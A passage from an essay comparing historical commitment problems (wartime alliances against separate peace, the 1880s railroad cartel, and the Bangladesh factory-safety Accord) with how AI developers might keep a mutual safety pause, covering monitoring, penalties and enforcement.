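Franklin's letters from these weeks, published by Project Gutenberg, show that the French reaction was mild at first. Vergennes told him that the commissioners had managed well, and that British recognition of independence removed a major obstacle to a general peace. Two weeks later, Vergennes learned that an American ship with a British passport was about to carry the articles to Congress. He complained that the commissioners were about to give Americans "a certain hope of peace" without asking how France's talks were going. If Americans thought the war was over, they might stop supporting it, whatever Article 8 required.

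Franklin replied to Vergennes on 17 December that there would be no peace with Britain until France had made its own. He admitted only to a breach of *bienséance*, or good manners. He warned that "the whole edifice sinks to the ground" if France stopped its financial help. He hoped Vergennes would keep the quarrel secret because, he said, the British were already flattering themselves that they had divided the allies.

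A week later, the ship was ready to leave with money aboard. In a January 1783 letter about the American request for another loan, Livingston argued that France would probably keep paying because it would not want to lose the benefit of all it had spent by refusing a little more. France could punish the Americans only by damaging an ally it still needed, so its threat to do so was weak.

The French foreign ministry drafted a statement for the commissioners to sign, affirming that relations between America and Britain would remain unchanged until France made peace. The draft, dated 2 January 1783, also mentions a concern that newspapers calling the articles a preliminary treaty might mislead people. In their notes to *Draft of a Declaration to Be Made by the American Peace Commissioners*, the Founders Online editors strongly suspect that Vergennes never showed it to Franklin. On 20 January,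 Britain and France concluded their own preliminaries, and the Americans and British declared an end to hostilities.

In Philadelphia, a committee of Congress proposed to thank the commissioners, have them disclose the secret article, and say that Congress wished they had shown France the treaty before signing. News of the general peace arrived on 24 March, and Congress dropped the matter.

The commissioners disobeyed Congress but kept the promise in Article 8, which banned a separate peace but not separate talks. Still, once the Americans had secured their terms, they had little reason to fight for anyone else's, and Britain knew this while it was bargaining with France. An ally can therefore weaken its partner's bargaining position without breaking a promise of this kind.

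### Russia leaves the Entente, 1914 to 1918

Britain, France and Russia promised in London on 5 September 1914, about a month after the First World War began, not to make peace separately. They also promised not to demand peace terms without the agreement of each of their allies. The operative text of the *Declaration between the United Kingdom, France, and Russia* in the UK Treaty Series (1915) consists of these two promises, each one sentence long. The duty began at once because the war had already started.

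Newspapers quickly saw the purpose. Papers Past's *Stronger Than Ever* reproduces a report from that week in which London's *Daily Telegraph* predicted that Germany would try to split the alliance. The newspaper thought Germany might offer Russia some of Austria-Hungary's provinces, or offer France lenient terms so that Germany could concentrate on Britain and Russia.

Unlike the 1778 treaty, the declaration did not name a shared goal, so the Entente powers could keep adding war aims, and each addition might prolong the war for everyone. In 1915, Britain and France secretly agreed that Russia should have Constantinople, and the three allies promised Italy Austrian territory if it joined them. Japan accepted the no-separate-peace declaration that October. After Italy decided to accept it too, all five governments signed a new *Declaration* in the UK Treaty Series (1915); the UK Parliament's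 *Declaration between the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Japan, and Russia* dates the signatures to 30 November. The United States joined the war in 1917 without signing and made its own peace with Germany in 1921.

The Provisional Government that replaced Tsar Nicholas II in March 1917 promised to honour Russia's commitments and launched another offensive that summer, which failed. The Bolsheviks, who had campaigned for an end to the war, overthrew the government in November. The next day they called on all the countries at war to begin peace talks. They also published the tsar's secret treaties, whose war aims they rejected.

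Allied officers at Russian army headquarters protested that a separate armistice would violate the 1914 declaration. The British ambassador, George Buchanan, instead recommended releasing Russia from its promise, so that its people could decide whether to accept Germany's terms or go on fighting. He thought that holding an exhausted country to its word would only turn it against the allies. French and Italian leaders opposed the idea, and the allies never formally released Russia. A release would have kept some goodwill in Russia, but it might also have encouraged other exhausted allies to ask for one.

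The Bolsheviks signed an armistice with Germany and its allies in December. Germany's peace terms were so harsh that Leon Trotsky, the chief Russian negotiator, walked out in February 1918 and declared that Russia would neither fight nor sign. The German army advanced again, and Russia signed the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk on 3 March, giving up Poland, Ukraine and the Baltic lands, along with roughly a third of the old empire's population.

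Germany imposed that loss, not the allies. By negotiating alone, Russia had given up allied support that might have got it better terms. The allies responded more slowly and with mixed motives. They landed troops in Russia in 1918, partly hoping to reopen the eastern front, and supported the Bolsheviks' opponents. They also left the Bolshevik government out of the Paris peace conference.

Russia's departure also hurt the other allies. Germany moved dozens of divisions west and launched a great offensive in France on 21 March. But the remaining allies stayed together, helped by the arrival of American troops. When they defeated Germany in November, they made it renounce the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk.

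A treaty normally continues to bind a country after its government changes. The Provisional Government kept Russia's promise not to make a separate peace, although it had just overthrown the ruler who made it. The Bolsheviks, who took power in the next revolution, broke the promise because they did not want what the allies were fighting for. They thought the war served the interests of the ruling classes, so victory was worth little to them, and their hold on power depended on ending the fighting.

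### France asks Britain for release, 1940

Britain and France made a stricter promise on 28 March 1940, during the Second World War. Neither would negotiate or conclude an armistice or peace treaty during the war except by mutual agreement. The ban on negotiating would have ruled out the separate talks that Franklin and his colleagues held with Britain in 1782. Britain and France also promised not to discuss peace terms until they had agreed on what each needed for its security, and to keep working together after the war.

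The agreement lasted less than three months. Germany invaded France on 10 May and broke through within days. On 13 June, the French prime minister, Paul Reynaud, asked Winston Churchill what Britain would do if France could not continue fighting and had to ask for release from the agreement. Churchill said that he would not waste time on reproaches but could not agree to release France. The two decided to appeal to President Roosevelt for help first.

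Two days later, Reynaud's cabinet wanted to find out what terms Germany would offer. Britain replied on 16 June that France had made its promise as a republic, so a change of prime minister would not cancel it. But Britain would let France ask about an armistice if the French fleet sailed for British ports at once. Britain would fight on and take no part in the inquiry.

The condition concerned the French navy, one of the largest in the world. Germany might have used French ships to help invade Britain or cut off British supplies. Britain could not stop the German army from occupying France, but if the ships had been in British ports during the talks, France could have left the war without strengthening Germany.

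That afternoon, Britain suspended this reply and offered instead to unite Britain and France as a single country. Churchill's government hoped this would give Reynaud a reason to keep fighting from French North Africa. Many of Reynaud's ministers suspected that Britain wanted to take over the French empire, and others saw no use in joining a country they expected to be defeated soon too. Reynaud resigned that evening. His successor, Marshal Philippe Pétain, asked Germany for terms within hours, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

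France had not met Britain's one condition for consent, which was that the French ships sail, though Pétain's defenders later argued that Britain had in effect released France from its commitment. Under the wording of the March agreement, asking for terms was itself a breach. Nobody needed to detect the breach, because the French had discussed the matter with Britain for days.

The armistice required most French warships to return to port and disarm under German or Italian supervision. Germany promised not to use them, and Admiral François Darlan, who commanded the French navy, assured Britain that he would never let Germany have them. Churchill's government would not rely on either promise. On 3 July, a British force outside the Algerian port of Mers-el-Kébir told the French squadron there to join Britain, sail to a distant port and disarm, or sink its ships. When the French admiral refused,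 the British opened fire and killed nearly 1,300 French sailors.

French crews kept Darlan's promise in November 1942, sinking the fleet at Toulon when German troops tried to seize it. Britain had no way to know in 1940 that they would, and misjudging this might have lost it the war. It had left the fleet under French control while the alliance was strong. By the time it asked for the ships, the French government was collapsing and had little reason to give up its best remaining bargaining chip with Germany.

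### The promise that held, 1942 to 1945

On 1 January 1942, a few weeks after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, 26 governments led by the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China signed the Declaration by United Nations. Each promised to use its full resources against the Axis powers it was at war with, and not to make a separate armistice or peace with the enemy. Any country helping to defeat Hitler could join, and 21 more had joined by the end of the war.

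The wording about full resources let the Soviet Union remain neutral in the Pacific without breaking its word while other allies fought Japan, and it did so until August 1945. The Soviet Union was at peace with Japan and did not want to fight on two fronts, so it might not have signed the declaration without that flexibility.

None of the main allies made a separate peace with Germany, partly because they shared an aim. The declaration called complete victory essential, and Hitler's war threatened the survival of the Soviet state and of millions of its people. Yet the Entente powers had also wanted to defeat Germany, and Russia still left. The alternative to fighting on was different in the Second World War. Lenin could get peace in 1918 by giving up territory, but Stalin had good reason to doubt any new promise from Hitler, who had broken their non-aggression pact by invading the Soviet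 Union in 1941. An enemy that nobody trusts cannot easily persuade one ally to make a separate peace. Hitler also showed little interest in offering terms.

The policy of unconditional surrender may have strengthened the alliance later, but it cannot explain why the promise not to make a separate peace held for the first year. Roosevelt and Churchill announced the policy at Casablanca in January 1943. By then the promise had already held through the summer of 1942, when German armies were advancing towards Stalingrad and the Caucasus. The policy ruled out bargaining with Germany, Italy or Japan over terms. This made a breach easier to recognise, because an ally that discussed terms with Germany would already be departing from the policy. It also reassured Stalin, who had long waited for a western invasion of France and feared that his allies would leave the Soviet Union to do the fighting.

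An ally that made a separate peace also risked losing American aid. The Soviet Union received about $11 billion worth of trucks, aircraft, food and other supplies under the Lend-Lease programme, but most of it arrived from 1943 onwards, when the Soviet Union was already winning. Stalin was probably most tempted to leave the war before then. The prospect of future aid may have mattered at that stage, but aid cannot explain why the United States, which was providing it, stayed in the war.

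The allies also watched each other. During 1943, rumours spread that German and Soviet agents were meeting in Stockholm, and historians still disagree about how serious any contacts were. In March 1945, American officials met an SS general in Switzerland to discuss the surrender of German forces in Italy, and excluded Soviet officers. Stalin accused his allies of making a deal behind his back, and Roosevelt angrily denied it. When the Germans in Italy surrendered a few weeks later, a Soviet officer attended the ceremony.

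In early May 1945, Germany's last government tried to surrender to the western allies alone, so that its soldiers could escape Soviet captivity. The American commander, Dwight Eisenhower, insisted on a surrender on all fronts. This is the clearest case in which the western allies turned down a separate deal, but it was a weak test of their commitment, because Germany had already lost and a separate surrender would have saved them little fighting while risking a clash with the Soviet army.

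These explanations are hard to separate because the alliance had all of these advantages at once. The timing is evidence against unconditional surrender as the original cause, and it makes aid unlikely as the only cause. The lack of a credible German offer is the explanation that best fits the whole period. From 1943 the allies also expected to win, so each had reason to stay until the end and claim its share of the settlement.

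The declaration did not state when the promise not to make a separate peace ended, and six years after the fighting the former allies were arguing about whether it still applied. When the United States prepared a peace treaty with Japan in 1950, the Soviet Union cited the promise. The Americans answered that the allies had meant it to keep everyone fighting until victory, which they had done, and that it did not give one country a permanent veto over peace. In 1951, 48 countries signed the treaty with Japan without the Soviet Union.

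### How often allies keep their word

Larger samples show that allies often break wartime promises, though researchers disagree on how often. In *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability*, Leeds, Long and Mitchell (2000) compared what treaties required with what allies did when war came between 1816 and 1944, and found that allies kept their promises 74.5 percent of the time. An earlier, widely quoted estimate was about a quarter, largely because it counted allies as unreliable if they did not join a war, even when their treaties did not require them to.

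Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the period to 2003 and found that states fulfilled their commitments about 50 percent of the time. The rate was 66 percent before 1945 and 22 percent afterwards. The later decades therefore account for most of the gap between the two studies. But the studies also report different rates for the years before 1945, so the result depends partly on how researchers classify the treaties and judge compliance.

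| Type of promise | Share kept, 1816 to 2003 (percent) |
|---|---|
| To stay neutral | 78 |
| To join an attack | 74 |
| To defend an ally | 41 |
| Not to attack each other | 37 |

In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's figures, states usually kept promises to stay neutral but broke most of their promises not to attack each other. Both promises require restraint, so the figures do not support a simple rule that refraining from an action is easier than fighting for another state. States kept their offensive alliance promises at a high rate, possibly because they often sign them with a particular war in mind, so their interests have less time to change before the promise comes due.

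Both studies cover only alliances tested by war. An alliance that looks strong enough to deter an attack may never enter the figures, while an enemy may attack a country because its allies look unreliable. The rates could therefore understate how reliable alliances are in general. Each rate also combines several kinds of promise, so neither shows how likely an ally is to keep a promise not to make a separate peace. Coming to an ally's aid and staying until the end are separate decisions. Russia would count as loyal in August 1914 but disloyal in March 1918, when it made a separate peace. *Exiting the Coalition* (Weisiger 2016) examines the decision to stay until the end.

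### When a partner no longer gains

In three of the four cases, one partner had little left to gain from fighting on. The Americans had obtained what they wanted in 1782, the Bolsheviks did not want what their allies wanted, and Pétain's government believed that the war was lost. Only the Americans kept their promise, and they gave up little by doing so. They waited 51 days between signing their articles and the end of hostilities, which protected their access to French loans. The Americans would have faced a much harder choice if France had fought on for years to win Gibraltar for Spain.

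The previous section showed that the loss of future cooperation can deter cheating only if the potential cheater values that cooperation. Pétain's government expected Britain to lose within weeks, so it placed little value on future cooperation with Britain. The Bolsheviks expected revolutions to overthrow the allied governments too. In both cases, the threat of losing the alliance was weakest when the other allies most needed it to deter a separate peace.

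An ally in that position may still accept a condition in return for permission to leave, as Britain hoped France would in June 1940. Allies should settle that condition when they make the promise, while everyone still expects to gain from it. Britain and France could have agreed in March that either could seek an armistice if it first moved its warships out of the enemy's reach. Discussing such a term might have been embarrassing before the fighting had begun in France, and a desperate government could still have ignored it. But the French navy would have had orders ready, and Britain would not have had to invent a condition on the day Reynaud's government fell.

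## The American railroad cartel of the 1880s

The railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast in the 1880s formed a cartel, an agreement between competing firms to limit competition and keep prices up. A member could break the agreement by giving private discounts, which were harder to detect than a wartime ally's decision to stop fighting. The cartel, called the Joint Executive Committee, kept weekly records that survive, so economists can estimate how well its members restrained themselves.

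### How the railroads restrained each other

The cartel began in 1879, and its main members were the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. Laying track to the coast was expensive, but once it was built, hauling another carload of grain cost little. If the railroads competed until the rate only just covered the cost of running the trains, they could never recover what they had spent on construction. Yet each could fill its empty cars by charging slightly less than the others.

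The members hired Albert Fink, whom the MIT economist Glenn Ellison describes as the premier cartel consultant of the day. Fink announced an official rate, for example 30 cents per hundred pounds, and each railroad had an agreed share of the traffic. Fink could not see secret discounts, so he paid men to record the freight cars leaving Chicago, and the committee gave its members the figures every week. A railroad whose share had dropped could then see which competitor had gained, but not whether that competitor had cut its price or more shippers than usual had wanted to send grain to Philadelphia that week.

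The members did not hide their agreement. *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) notes that it predates both the federal railroad commission of 1887 and the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels. But American courts generally refused to enforce agreements that restrained trade, so a railroad could not sue a member that undercut it. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) describes many later international cartels whose members could likewise meet openly, gather information and penalise each other, but could not ask a third party to enforce the deal.

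The railroads punished suspected cheating with price wars. They cut the official rate, sometimes by half, and kept it low for weeks before raising it again. This cost every member money, including those that had kept the agreement. The agreement had no end date, but each price war suspended it, and in 1887 Congress banned railroad agreements to divide traffic or revenue, known as pools.

The members also had to agree on what was fair. Their lines ended at different ports, and an 1877 agreement set different rates for each port. Daish's (1918) collection of documents includes that agreement, Fink's 1881 report on rates to the coast, and the resolutions by which the railroads appointed an outside commission in 1882.

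### Why innocent firms get punished

In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, Green and Porter (1984) explain how a cartel can survive when its members see only a noisy signal of each other's actions. In the repeated game between two developers, each firm could see a breach clearly, so the threat of endless racing deterred breaches and neither firm had to carry it out. In Green and Porter's model, no firm ever cheats, but the firms still have to carry out their threat repeatedly.

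In their model, several firms sell the same product. Each decides privately how much to produce, and all see the market price. The price falls if one firm produces more than its share, but also if demand is weak, and the firms cannot observe demand directly. They therefore agree on a trigger price. While the market price stays above it, each firm limits its output. Once the price drops below it, they all compete for a fixed number of weeks as they would without a cartel, and then return to restraint.

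Suppose a firm earns *C* in a cooperative week and *P* in a week of price war, and a war lasts *L* weeks. Let *f* be the chance of a false alarm, meaning that the price drops below the trigger in a cooperative week although nobody has cheated. If δ is the weekly discount factor, a firm that keeps the agreement can expect to earn

*P*/(1 − δ) + (*C* − *P*)/(1 − δ + *f*(δ − δᴸ⁺¹)).

The first term is what the firm would earn if it competed forever, and the second is what the cartel adds. Without false alarms, *f* is 0 and the total is *C*/(1 − δ), which is what the firm would earn if restraint never broke down. More frequent false alarms and longer wars both shrink the second term.

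A firm that overproduces earns more this week but makes a price war more likely. Restraint holds only if the expected loss from that added risk is at least as large as the gain. With the payoffs from the developers' game, a firm gets 4 for a week of restraint, 6 for a week of cheating and 2 for a week of price war. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the chance of a false alarm is 2.5 percent a week and a war lasts ten weeks. The firms then cooperate for an average of 40 weeks between wars, so each averages 3.6 a week over time. When a war starts, a patient firm gets 1.6 a week less than that average for ten weeks, a loss of 16. A week of cheating gains the firm 2, so cheating has no net benefit if it raises the chance of a war by at least 2/16, or 12.5 percentage points.

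The next table repeats the calculation for other lengths of war.

| Weeks of price war | Average weekly earnings | Added risk of war needed to deter cheating (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.78 | 22.5 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 12.5 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 7.5 |
| 40 | 3.00 | 5.0 |

If the firms have trouble telling cheating from bad luck, they need longer price wars, and they all earn less. With these payoffs, even an endless war deters cheating only if cheating at least doubles the chance of an alarm. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare give a similar limit for a simpler model, in which a firm loses all its customers when a rival undercuts it. In that model, the scheme can work only if honest firms lose all their customers by bad luck less than half the time.

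In the model, the firms start competing after a low price even though each can work out that the others had no reason to cheat and that weak demand was to blame. If they let the low price pass, a firm could cheat the next time and expect them to let that pass too. Once the others have started competing, a firm that keeps limiting its output only loses sales.

The cartel's members can make price wars rarer or shorter by demanding less restraint from each other. Setting the agreed price slightly below what a monopolist would charge costs them almost no profit but makes cheating less tempting. Green and Porter point out that the best agreement for the firms therefore gives up some profit in normal weeks.

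Green and Porter thought the railroads of the 1880s fitted their assumptions quite well. However, their model assumes a stable industry, and new railroads joined the Chicago trade during these years, so the cartel had to allot them shares. Firms in the model also see the price but not each other's output, whereas Fink could count output but could not see what shippers really paid. This second difference matters less, since Green and Porter say firms could watch their market shares instead, as long as the shares were an imperfect guide to cheating.

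### What the weekly figures reveal

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railroads had switched between cooperation and competition, as they would if price wars were part of a working cartel. Many economists had instead taken price wars as evidence that a cartel had collapsed. Porter had 328 weeks of data from 1880 to 1886. Ellison's lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, list the main variables: total grain shipments, the official rate, whether ships could use the Great Lakes, and whether newspapers reported a price war.

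Low rates attract freight, but heavy traffic can also push rates up, so Porter needed to separate the two effects. He used one equation for what shippers wanted and another for how the railroads set their rates:

log *Q* = α₀ − α₁ log *p* + α₂ *Lakes* + *u*

log *p* = β₀ + β₁ log *Q* + β₂ *I* + *v*

Here *Q* is shipments, *p* is the rate, and *u* and *v* are random shocks. *Lakes* is 1 when ships can sail and 0 when ice blocks the route. *I* is 1 in cooperative weeks and 0 during price wars. Ice increases the demand for rail shipping but should not otherwise change how the railroads set rates, so Porter could use it to estimate the second equation. A price war changes the rate but should not otherwise change how much grain people want to ship, so he could use the wars to estimate the first equation.

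When Porter used newspaper reports to identify price wars, he found that rates were about 47 percent higher in cooperative weeks. Because the reports might be wrong, he then classified the weeks statistically, using the estimates that made the observed rates and shipments most likely. The gap grew to 72 percent. Rates averaged about 28 cents in cooperative weeks and about 16 cents during price wars, which accounted for roughly 28 percent of the weeks.

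The second version explained 86 percent of the variation in rates, compared with 32 percent for the first. Some of that improvement is automatic, because a procedure that can label any low-priced week a price war will fit the prices better. But changes in cost can hardly explain how suddenly the rate moved. At the start of the first war, it fell from 35 cents to 16 in a single week.

Porter's estimates didn't explain why the railroads kept their rates so low. He found that a 1 percent rise in the rate reduced shipments by only 0.8 percent, so the railroads could have collected more money while carrying less grain, as a well-run cartel would have done. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, repeated the analysis but allowed unusually high or low demand to carry over from one week to the next. He found that shipments fell by 1.8 percent, which resolves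 the puzzle because raising the rate would have reduced revenue.

The new figure also makes the cartel look more successful. If price wars brought the rate down to the cost of running the trains, Porter's 72 percent gap means that 42 percent of the cooperative rate was a margin above that cost. Multiplying this margin by 0.8 gives 0.34, on a scale where 0 means charging no more than cost and 1 means charging what a monopolist would. Three equal firms would reach about the same level without any agreement if each chose its own volume. Ellison's estimates put the cartel at 0.85, so in cooperative weeks it charged nearly as much as a monopolist would have.

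| | Porter | Ellison |
|---|---|---|
| Rate in cooperative weeks, compared with price wars | 72 percent higher | about 80 percent higher |
| Fall in shipments when the rate rises 1 percent | 0.8 percent | 1.8 percent |
| Pricing, from cost (0) to monopoly (1) | 0.34 | 0.85 |
| Does one week's conduct depend on the last? | No | Yes |

The last row matters because Green and Porter's theory predicts unbroken stretches of war. Porter's procedure treated each week separately, so it could place a lone cooperative week in the middle of a war. Ellison found that cooperation continued into the next week 97 percent of the time, and war continued 93 percent of the time. A war therefore had about an even chance of lasting ten more weeks.

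Ellison also examined what triggered the price wars. Under Green and Porter's theory, they should follow weeks in which a railroad seemed to have cheated. Wars were somewhat more likely after one railroad had taken an unusually large share of the traffic, but the evidence is thin because the data contain only eight to eleven wars. The effect was also too weak to deter cheating. Ellison estimated that a railroad that cheated would gain about 10 percent in market share, while the risk of war would rise by only a few percent.

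Fink may have been too slow to start price wars. Ellison found signs that some members cheated by giving secret discounts in weeks when demand was suspiciously high. Fink may instead have used a better signal that the surviving figures don't capture. The data may also misdate the wars, since they record the official rate, and members could have been giving discounts before it fell. Ellison found little support for Rotemberg and Saloner's competing theory that price wars break out during booms because firms then have the most to gain from cheating.

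Some rate cuts may not have been punishments. *Cartel stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886* links cuts in the official rate to the approach of spring, when the lakes would reopen to cheap shipping. It also finds that unexpected changes in demand and the entry of new railroads contributed.

Debt may have made the railroads less patient. *The JEC Revisited* compares them with the express companies of the same period, whose cartel never broke down. The express companies were creditors, whereas the railroads had borrowed heavily and might go bankrupt before they could collect later profits. An AI developer that has to keep raising money may be in a similar position.

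### How long cartels last

Porter treats the Joint Executive Committee as a single cartel that survived several price wars. Levenstein and Suslow, who reviewed dozens of studies, count it as three separate cartels that lasted 1.7 years on average. By that count, it was the least stable in the 19 industries whose detailed case studies they compared. Railroad pools in the American South lasted about three times as long, even though Fink had organised the main one too. This may be because southern lines competed less directly. Historian Gabriel Kolko thought they were too weak to survive a long price war, which would have made the threat of one more effective.

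Cartels in general do better than the northern railroads did. Across the nine large samples that Levenstein and Suslow compare, average cartel duration ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. The longest average comes from Japanese export cartels that had their government's active support. Individual durations varied widely. Among 42 international cartels prosecuted in the 1990s, many lasted only a year, but about twice as many lasted four to six years. The samples may not be representative, because prosecutors chose many of the cases and historians may prefer cartels with long or eventful histories. Long-lasting cartels were also not necessarily successful, since some existed on paper for years with little effect on prices.

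Levenstein and Suslow conclude that new competitors and disputes over terms end cartels more often than cheating does. Members may bargain more easily as they get to know each other, but the longer prices stay high, the more time outsiders have to enter the market. A single reluctant firm can stop a cartel from getting started. When producers of the pesticide aluminium phosphide tried to fix prices in 1990, one major producer refused to raise its prices, and the attempt collapsed within a year.

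A price war can also be part of the bargaining. Levenstein's *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?* uses the records of a cartel that sold bromine, a chemical used in medicines, before the First World War. It distinguishes wars that punished suspected cheating from wars over the terms of a new agreement. The two would be hard to tell apart from price data alone.

Most successful cartels invest in ways to prevent cheating so that they seldom need a price war. The strongest method is a joint sales agency, which sells every member's output so that no member can offer a secret discount. Other cartels send their figures to an outsider. Several European ones reported to Fides, a Swiss company that returned only the combined totals.

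The citric acid producers who fixed prices from 1991 to 1995 penalised only the offender. They shared monthly sales figures, and a company that sold more than its quota had to buy citric acid the next year from a member that had sold less. Senior executives set the broad terms, and managers handled the daily work. American sugar refiners met every week to adjust their agreement, partly because members kept finding new ways to compete that the rules did not cover. In a study of international cartels between the world wars, Suslow found that cartels lasted longer when their members had agreed on penalties in advance. Uncertain demand shortened their lives, and it affected how long they lasted more than how they were organised did.

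Having few members helps a cartel less than theory suggests. In one American sample, 52 percent of cartels with up to ten firms lasted at least six years, compared with 64 percent of larger ones. Large cartels usually had a trade association to run them, which may have made up for the difficulty of coordinating so many firms.

### From freight to AI research

A cartel restrains output to raise its members' profits at its customers' expense. AI developers that paused for safety would give up profit to lower a risk they share with everyone else. The railroads could see the reward for restraint in their accounts each week, whereas a developer might never know whether a pause had prevented a disaster. Managers who doubt the danger would see only the lost revenue, though those who fear it would be less tempted to cheat.

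Freight is also much easier to count than research. Every grain car left Chicago in plain view, with the railroad's name painted on its side. Outsiders could measure how much computing power a developer uses, but they could not tell from that what the computers were doing, just as Fink could not tell from his car counts what shippers had paid.

The railroads' main penalty, a price war, would work badly for AI developers. When a price war ended, the railroads could raise the rate again. Developers who punished suspected cheating with ten weeks of racing would still have the more capable systems afterwards, and the danger the pause was meant to prevent. A false alarm would do the same damage. A penalty like the one citric acid producers used would avoid this, because the offender compensates the other members while the restraint continues.

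## The Bangladesh factory-safety agreement between clothing firms

On 24 April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed five garment factories, collapsed and killed at least 1,138 people. Large cracks had appeared the day before, but managers ordered the workers back inside. Within weeks, dozens of competing clothing companies signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract to make their suppliers' factories safe. The other parties were two union federations based in Switzerland, IndustriALL and UNI. They could take a company to arbitration if it broke the contract, whereas the railroads of the 1880s had nobody outside their cartel to enforce their agreement.

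### A pledge that fell short

Before the collapse, most clothing companies relied on safety audits that they arranged themselves and did not publish. These audits could miss obvious dangers. In August 2012, auditors certified the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, where more than 250 workers died in a fire a few weeks later.

A company that demanded expensive repairs could also put itself at a disadvantage. The factory's owner would want higher prices to pay for the work, or could sell clothes to a less demanding buyer and leave the building unrepaired. Each company therefore had a reason to wait for the others.

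Unions and campaigners had already drafted a binding alternative. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013), their memorandum would have let unions take a company to arbitration and enforce the result in its home country. It would take effect once four companies had signed. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, and the German retailer Tchibo signed in 2012. Gap helped write the text but announced that October that it would run its own programme instead. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a pressure group, complained that Gap's programme left the company in control of the monitoring, gave unions no role and did not bind Gap to anything.

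The pledge still needed two more signatures when Rana Plaza collapsed. Most of the companies that then rushed to sign the Accord had passed up much the same kind of enforcement a year earlier, so the terms alone cannot explain why they signed. Public anger had made refusal more damaging. Common Dreams (2013) described campaigners' efforts to shame Gap and Walmart into joining, and quoted the safety specialist Garrett Brown, who thought the agreement was valuable because it got the industry's major companies to join together.

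### What the companies promised

The *Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh* (2013) required each company to ensure full inspection and repair of the factories that made at least 65 percent of its Bangladeshi goods. Its remaining suppliers got a more limited inspection for serious dangers, and any that failed also had to make repairs.

A safety inspector who worked for none of the companies, unions or factories ran the inspections. The inspector had two weeks to send each report to the factory, the workers' representatives and the companies, and at most six more weeks to publish it. A steering committee appointed the inspector but could not interfere with the inspections or reports without clear evidence of misconduct or incompetence. The companies and the unions each had up to three seats on the committee, and the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency, supplied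 a neutral chair.

When the inspector ordered repairs, every signatory that used the factory had to require it to complete them on a fixed schedule. If the factory refused, each signatory had to give it notice, then a warning, and finally stop buying from it. The mutual restraint was that each company gave up buying cheaply from suppliers that would not make their buildings safe. The organisation that ran the Accord also published a list of non-compliant suppliers, according to Just Style, a trade publication. A factory that lost one signatory's orders therefore could not easily replace them with another's.

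A company could have met these duties by leaving Bangladesh, which would have left workers without jobs. The signatories therefore promised to keep orders from their main suppliers roughly steady for two years, as long as the business remained commercially viable. They also promised to negotiate terms that made repairs affordable for the factories, through higher prices, loans or direct payments. Both promises left room for argument over what was viable or affordable.

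The companies shared the cost of running the programme in proportion to how much they bought, up to $500,000 a year each. This money paid for inspection and training. Each factory and its customers settled the cost of repairs separately.

Anyone could look up an unrepaired factory, but the public lists did not show which companies bought from it. The unions received that information through the steering committee, so they could tell much more easily than shoppers which company was failing in its duty.

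### Two brands before a tribunal

The unions used the arbitration clause twice in the first five years. They accused two global fashion brands of failing to make suppliers complete repairs on time and to negotiate terms that let the suppliers pay for the work. They asked the arbitrators to order each brand to put money for the repairs in escrow and pay extra wages to workers who had faced the danger.

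The steering committee heard the complaints first. In one case, according to the minutes quoted in the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Procedural Order No. 2* (2017), all three union members found merit in the charge and all three company members found none. If only the companies had held the right to enforce the contract, the complaint would have ended there.

The unions instead began arbitration against one brand in July 2016 and the other in October. The brands objected that the contract allowed arbitration only as an appeal from a committee decision, and that the deadlocked committee had made no decision. The three arbitrators rejected this objection in September 2017. They reasoned that the contract did not specify what a decision had to contain, and that the committee had investigated both complaints and told the parties the outcome in writing. Accepting the objection would have let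 the company members block any case by voting together.

Neither case reached a ruling on whether the brands had broken the contract. The first brand settled in December 2017. The second settled on 17 January 2018, eight days after the unions filed their latest written argument, according to the unions' law firm, Covington (2018). A hearing in The Hague was less than two months away.

IndustriALL's *Global unions reach US$2.3 million Bangladesh Accord settlement with multinational brand* (2018) reports that the brand in the second settlement agreed to pay $2 million towards repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 to the unions' fund for supporting workers in supply chains. Both brands' names remain confidential, as does the amount the first brand paid. LALIVE's *The accord on fire and building safety in Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the two settlements together covered more than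 200 factories. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Tribunal Issues Termination Orders Following Settlement by the Parties* (2018) records that the tribunal closed both cases in July 2018, after the parties confirmed that the brands had met the settlement terms.

The second brand's $2.3 million was more than four times the largest annual contribution the Accord could demand from a company. But the repair money was at most about $13,000 a factory, while a full set of repairs could cost hundreds of thousands. The brand also kept its name out of the newspapers, which may have been worth more than the payment to a consumer business. The unions needed about 15 months, and UNI Global Union says their lawyers worked without charge. A poorer or less well-connected enforcer might not have got as far.

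### The repairs and who paid for them

The Accord led to more than 100,000 safety improvements at 1,500 factories in its first five years, according to the Indian Textile Journal. By 30 June 2026, inspectors had recorded 156,325 hazards at the 1,773 factories then in the programme. The RMG Sustainability Council (2026), which now runs the inspections, had verified repairs to 81 percent of them, leaving nearly 30,000 without a confirmed repair. Part of this backlog dates from after 2013, because factories have joined since then and later inspections found 60,413 of the recorded hazards.

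These figures come from the programme and count repairs, not injuries or deaths prevented. They also omit factories that supply none of the signatories. In October 2025, a fire in the Mirpur district of Dhaka killed at least 16 people at a garment factory and chemical warehouse that, to the organisers' knowledge, no signatory had listed as a supplier. Repairs inside a factory also do not remove every danger around it. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* (2026) reports at least nine deaths in September 2026, when gas exploded near a factory's boundary and the fire spread to a vehicle park.

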